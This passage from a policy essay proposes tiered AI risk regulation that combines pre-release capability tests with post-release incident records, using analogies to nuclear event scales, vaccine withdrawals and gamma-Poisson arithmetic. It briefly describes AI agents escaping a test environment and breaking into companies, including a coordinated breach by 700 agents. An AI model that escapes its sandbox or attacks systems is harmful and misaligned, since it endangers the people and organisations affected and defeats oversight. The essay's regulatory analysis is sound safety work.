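However, INES is meant to tell the public how serious an event was, not to decide what a plant must do next. The response to a near miss can be much stronger than a middling level suggests. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. The hole had caused no accident, but the owner committed to keeping the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and changed its safety culture, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. An AI scheme that copied the Level 3 limit would also need to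 allow a strong response to near misses. It would have to cover deliberate misuse too, which INES excludes.

Medicines regulators use the two kinds of evidence in sequence. They use trials to decide whether a company may sell a drug or vaccine, and they can later restrict it in response to reports of side effects. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants, in August 1998. During the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, and health officials suspended the vaccine's use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

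Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, so trials of that size would have produced about one extra case on average. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Evidence of damage had changed both the earlier vaccine's status and the test that later ones had to pass. AI regulators could do the same by adding tests for any danger that an incident reveals. They would have to rely more on the first stage for open-weight models, since nobody can recall those.

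### A combined rule for AI

An AI scheme could borrow from all four. It would work as follows:

1. Before release, capability tests set a minimum tier for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. After release, an incident or near miss can raise the tier, provisionally at first.
3. To lower the tier again, the developer needs enough trouble-free use and direct evidence that its safeguards work.

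Even a perfectly clean record would not lower the capability minimum. The minimum could fall only if better tests showed that the model was less capable than people thought, or if outside defenses improved enough to make the ability less dangerous.

Suppose a model's tests put it in Tier 2 of 4 for cyberattacks. Three months after release, one of its agents escapes from a test environment and breaks into a company, but does little damage. The regulator moves the model to Tier 3 while investigators find out why. If they discover an ability that the original tests missed, Tier 3 becomes the new minimum. If the model did only what the tests had predicted and the cause was a badly configured environment, the developer fixes the environment and outsiders try to break it. The model then returns to Tier 2 after an agreed number of hours without a repeat.

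An incident should raise the tier of whatever it shows to be dangerous. After the Binance theft, for example, AI tools with access to an exchange's systems might move to a higher tier, while a chatbot running the same model could stay where it was.

Evidence of either capability or damage is enough to raise the tier, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Lowering the tier is deliberately harder because a period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than an incident is of danger, especially when the harm is rare.

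### How much should a clean record count?

A regulator can work this out with a gamma prior and Poisson counts. A Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing any number of independent events when they happen at a constant rate. The regulator doesn't know the rate, so a gamma distribution represents the uncertainty about it. The initial estimate, or prior, needs a mean and a weight, which is the number of hours of experience it is worth. With more experience, the mean becomes:

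new mean = (prior mean × prior weight + events) ÷ (prior weight + new hours)

Take a fairly common harm, such as a successful fraud, with a prior mean of 2 events per million hours and the weight of half a million hours. If people then use the system for 2 million hours and no fraud occurs, the mean falls to 0.4 per million hours:

(2 × 0.5 + 0) ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 0.4

If three frauds occur, the result is 1.6:

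(2 × 0.5 + 3) ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 1.6

Even three frauds lower the estimate slightly, because the prior predicted about four.

The mean is not a cautious estimate, because even after the clean record there is a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 1.2 per million hours (3 ÷ 2.5, a variant of the 3/*n* rule). A regulator who wanted to be 95 percent sure that the rate was below 1 per million hours would need another half a million clean hours.

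Now take a catastrophe with a prior mean of 0.001 per million hours and the weight of 1,000 million hours. Both priors have a shape of 1, meaning that each counts as one past event. The same clean record of 2 million hours has almost no effect:

(0.001 × 1,000 + 0) ÷ (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.000998

Two million clean hours lower the estimate by 0.2 percent, and halving it would take 1 billion. A service with a million hours of use a day would collect 2 million hours in a weekend but need almost three years to collect 1 billion.

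Damage records are therefore good evidence about frequent harms but weak evidence about rare ones. For fraud, a few million hours of experience soon outweigh the regulator's first guess. For a catastrophe, the estimate still depends almost entirely on that first guess, which has to come from capability tests and knowledge of attackers and defenses.

The record can still show that the first guess was badly wrong. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the tests missed something, and that if they did, the right prior has a mean of 1 catastrophe per million hours and the weight of a million hours. Two million clean hours would reduce that 1 percent to about 0.3 percent, while a single catastrophe in the same period would raise it to 53 percent. But by the time a catastrophe provides this evidence, the tier has already failed at its main purpose. A near miss can provide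 some of the same evidence with much less harm.

The method also needs a correction for new models, because the record belongs to the old one. The regulator could keep the old estimate but give it less weight. After the clean record on fraud, the estimate is 0.4 frauds per million hours, with the weight of 2.5 million hours. If one fraud occurs in the new model's first million hours, the estimate rises to 0.57 at full weight, or to 0.88 at a tenth of the weight. The right discount depends on how much the model has changed, which the regulator would also need capability tests to judge.

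### Proposals for combining the evidence

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes something close to the combined rule. Developers would track key risk indicators, which show how dangerous a model may be, and key control indicators, which show whether its safeguards are strong enough. When a risk indicator crossed its threshold, the developer would have to bring the safeguards up to a matching level. The indicators would come from tests before release, and after release they could include real incidents that the developer finds in its usage logs. For example, if language models caused enough cybersecurity incidents, the developer would add protections to make up for a risk estimate that had been too optimistic.

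Official guidance already asks for part of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both the EU's code of practice and a risk management profile from the US standards agency NIST call for monitoring after release. Developers can draw on data about where others have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. But they monitor inconsistently, rarely follow a common standard, and may run into privacy problems. Reporting to public incident databases is voluntary, and the databases don't work well together.

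Once the data is collected, somebody also has to use it to revise the risk estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10 percent for how it does this. The company had promised to update its risk areas and capability levels at least once a year, but had not explained how a danger discovered after release would lead to a new analysis. Google has revised its policy since then.

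Another assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), gives its top grade only where testing before release, certification and ongoing supervision are connected. This standard is sensible, but it does not specify how much an incident should change a tier. CISA's table sets out the equivalent rule for software flaws, but no leading AI developer has published anything as detailed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

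The Hugging Face breach happened during a capability test, so it was both a test result and an incident. If a regulator raised the models' tier for the ability they had shown and then raised it again for the break-in, one event would count twice. In the fraud example, entering each of the three frauds twice would give an estimate of 2.8 per million hours instead of 1.6:

(2 × 0.5 + 6) ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 2.8

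Taking the highest rating, as INES does, avoids the most obvious mistake, which is adding the ratings together. A model rated 3 for capability and 3 for incidents goes in Tier 3, whereas adding would put it in a higher tier without any new evidence. The regulator should also fix the prior before starting to count incidents, so that no event is included in both the prior and the count.

Deciding what counts as one event is harder. The Poisson calculation assumes independent events, but the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. A regulator who entered 700 events would greatly overestimate the rate. It would be better to enter one event and record its size separately, since size matters for severity.

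### Tiers that only rise

If every incident raised a system's tier, popular systems would end up in the highest tiers because more people used them. Basing tiers on incident rates avoids this, since a system with three frauds in 2 million hours has a better record than one with a single fraud in 100,000 hours. Provisional increases should also have an expiry date, so that a model doesn't stay in a higher tier just because nobody has finished the investigation.

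Making it too easy to lower a tier brings back the preparedness paradox. Suppose that during the 2 million hours without fraud, the developer's filters blocked 40 attempts, and investigators think half of them would otherwise have succeeded. The record with filters supports an estimate of 0.4 frauds per million hours. The record without them would have included 20 frauds:

(2 × 0.5 + 20) ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 8.4

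Removing the filters would therefore make fraud about 21 times as common. This is why the third part of the rule requires evidence about safeguards as well as a record of little observed damage. The developer could use that part to argue that one filter was redundant, for example by showing that it had blocked nothing that the others missed.

For the most serious dangers, a tier would seldom be lowered, because no realistic damage record is long enough to justify it. That seems acceptable to me as long as the minimum tier can change with new tests and better defenses.

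### Punishing openness

The most serious objection is that developers will stop reporting near misses if reports can raise their tier. The scheme can reduce this incentive by using a near miss to choose what to test next and basing the tier on the test results. Similarly, the US vulnerability database has given priority since April 2026 to analyzing flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. SecurityWeek reported that CISA's earlier directive also required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed deadlines.

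But a provisional increase still puts the developer at a disadvantage, and a rival that reports nothing avoids it. The regulator can correct for this by giving less credit for hours without a reported incident when the developer's monitoring is poor. If monitoring catches only a fraction of incidents, the regulator multiplies the hours of use by that fraction before adding them to the prior weight.

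Suppose two developers each have 2 million hours of use. The first catches every fraud and reports three, so its estimate is 1.6 per million hours, as before. The second reports none, but its monitoring would catch only 5 percent of frauds. Its 2 million hours count as 100,000:

(2 × 0.5 + 0) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 1.67

The developer that reported three frauds gets a slightly better estimate than the one that reported none. The second can improve its estimate by installing better monitoring, as long as that monitoring finds few frauds.

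The regulator needs a trustworthy estimate of the share of incidents that monitoring catches, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate it. Outside auditors could measure it by staging harmless incidents without warning and counting how many the developer detects and reports. If they staged 20 and the developer reported one, the estimate would be 5 percent. Twenty is a small sample, and real attackers may be better at hiding than auditors, so the regulator would have reason to assume a somewhat lower share.
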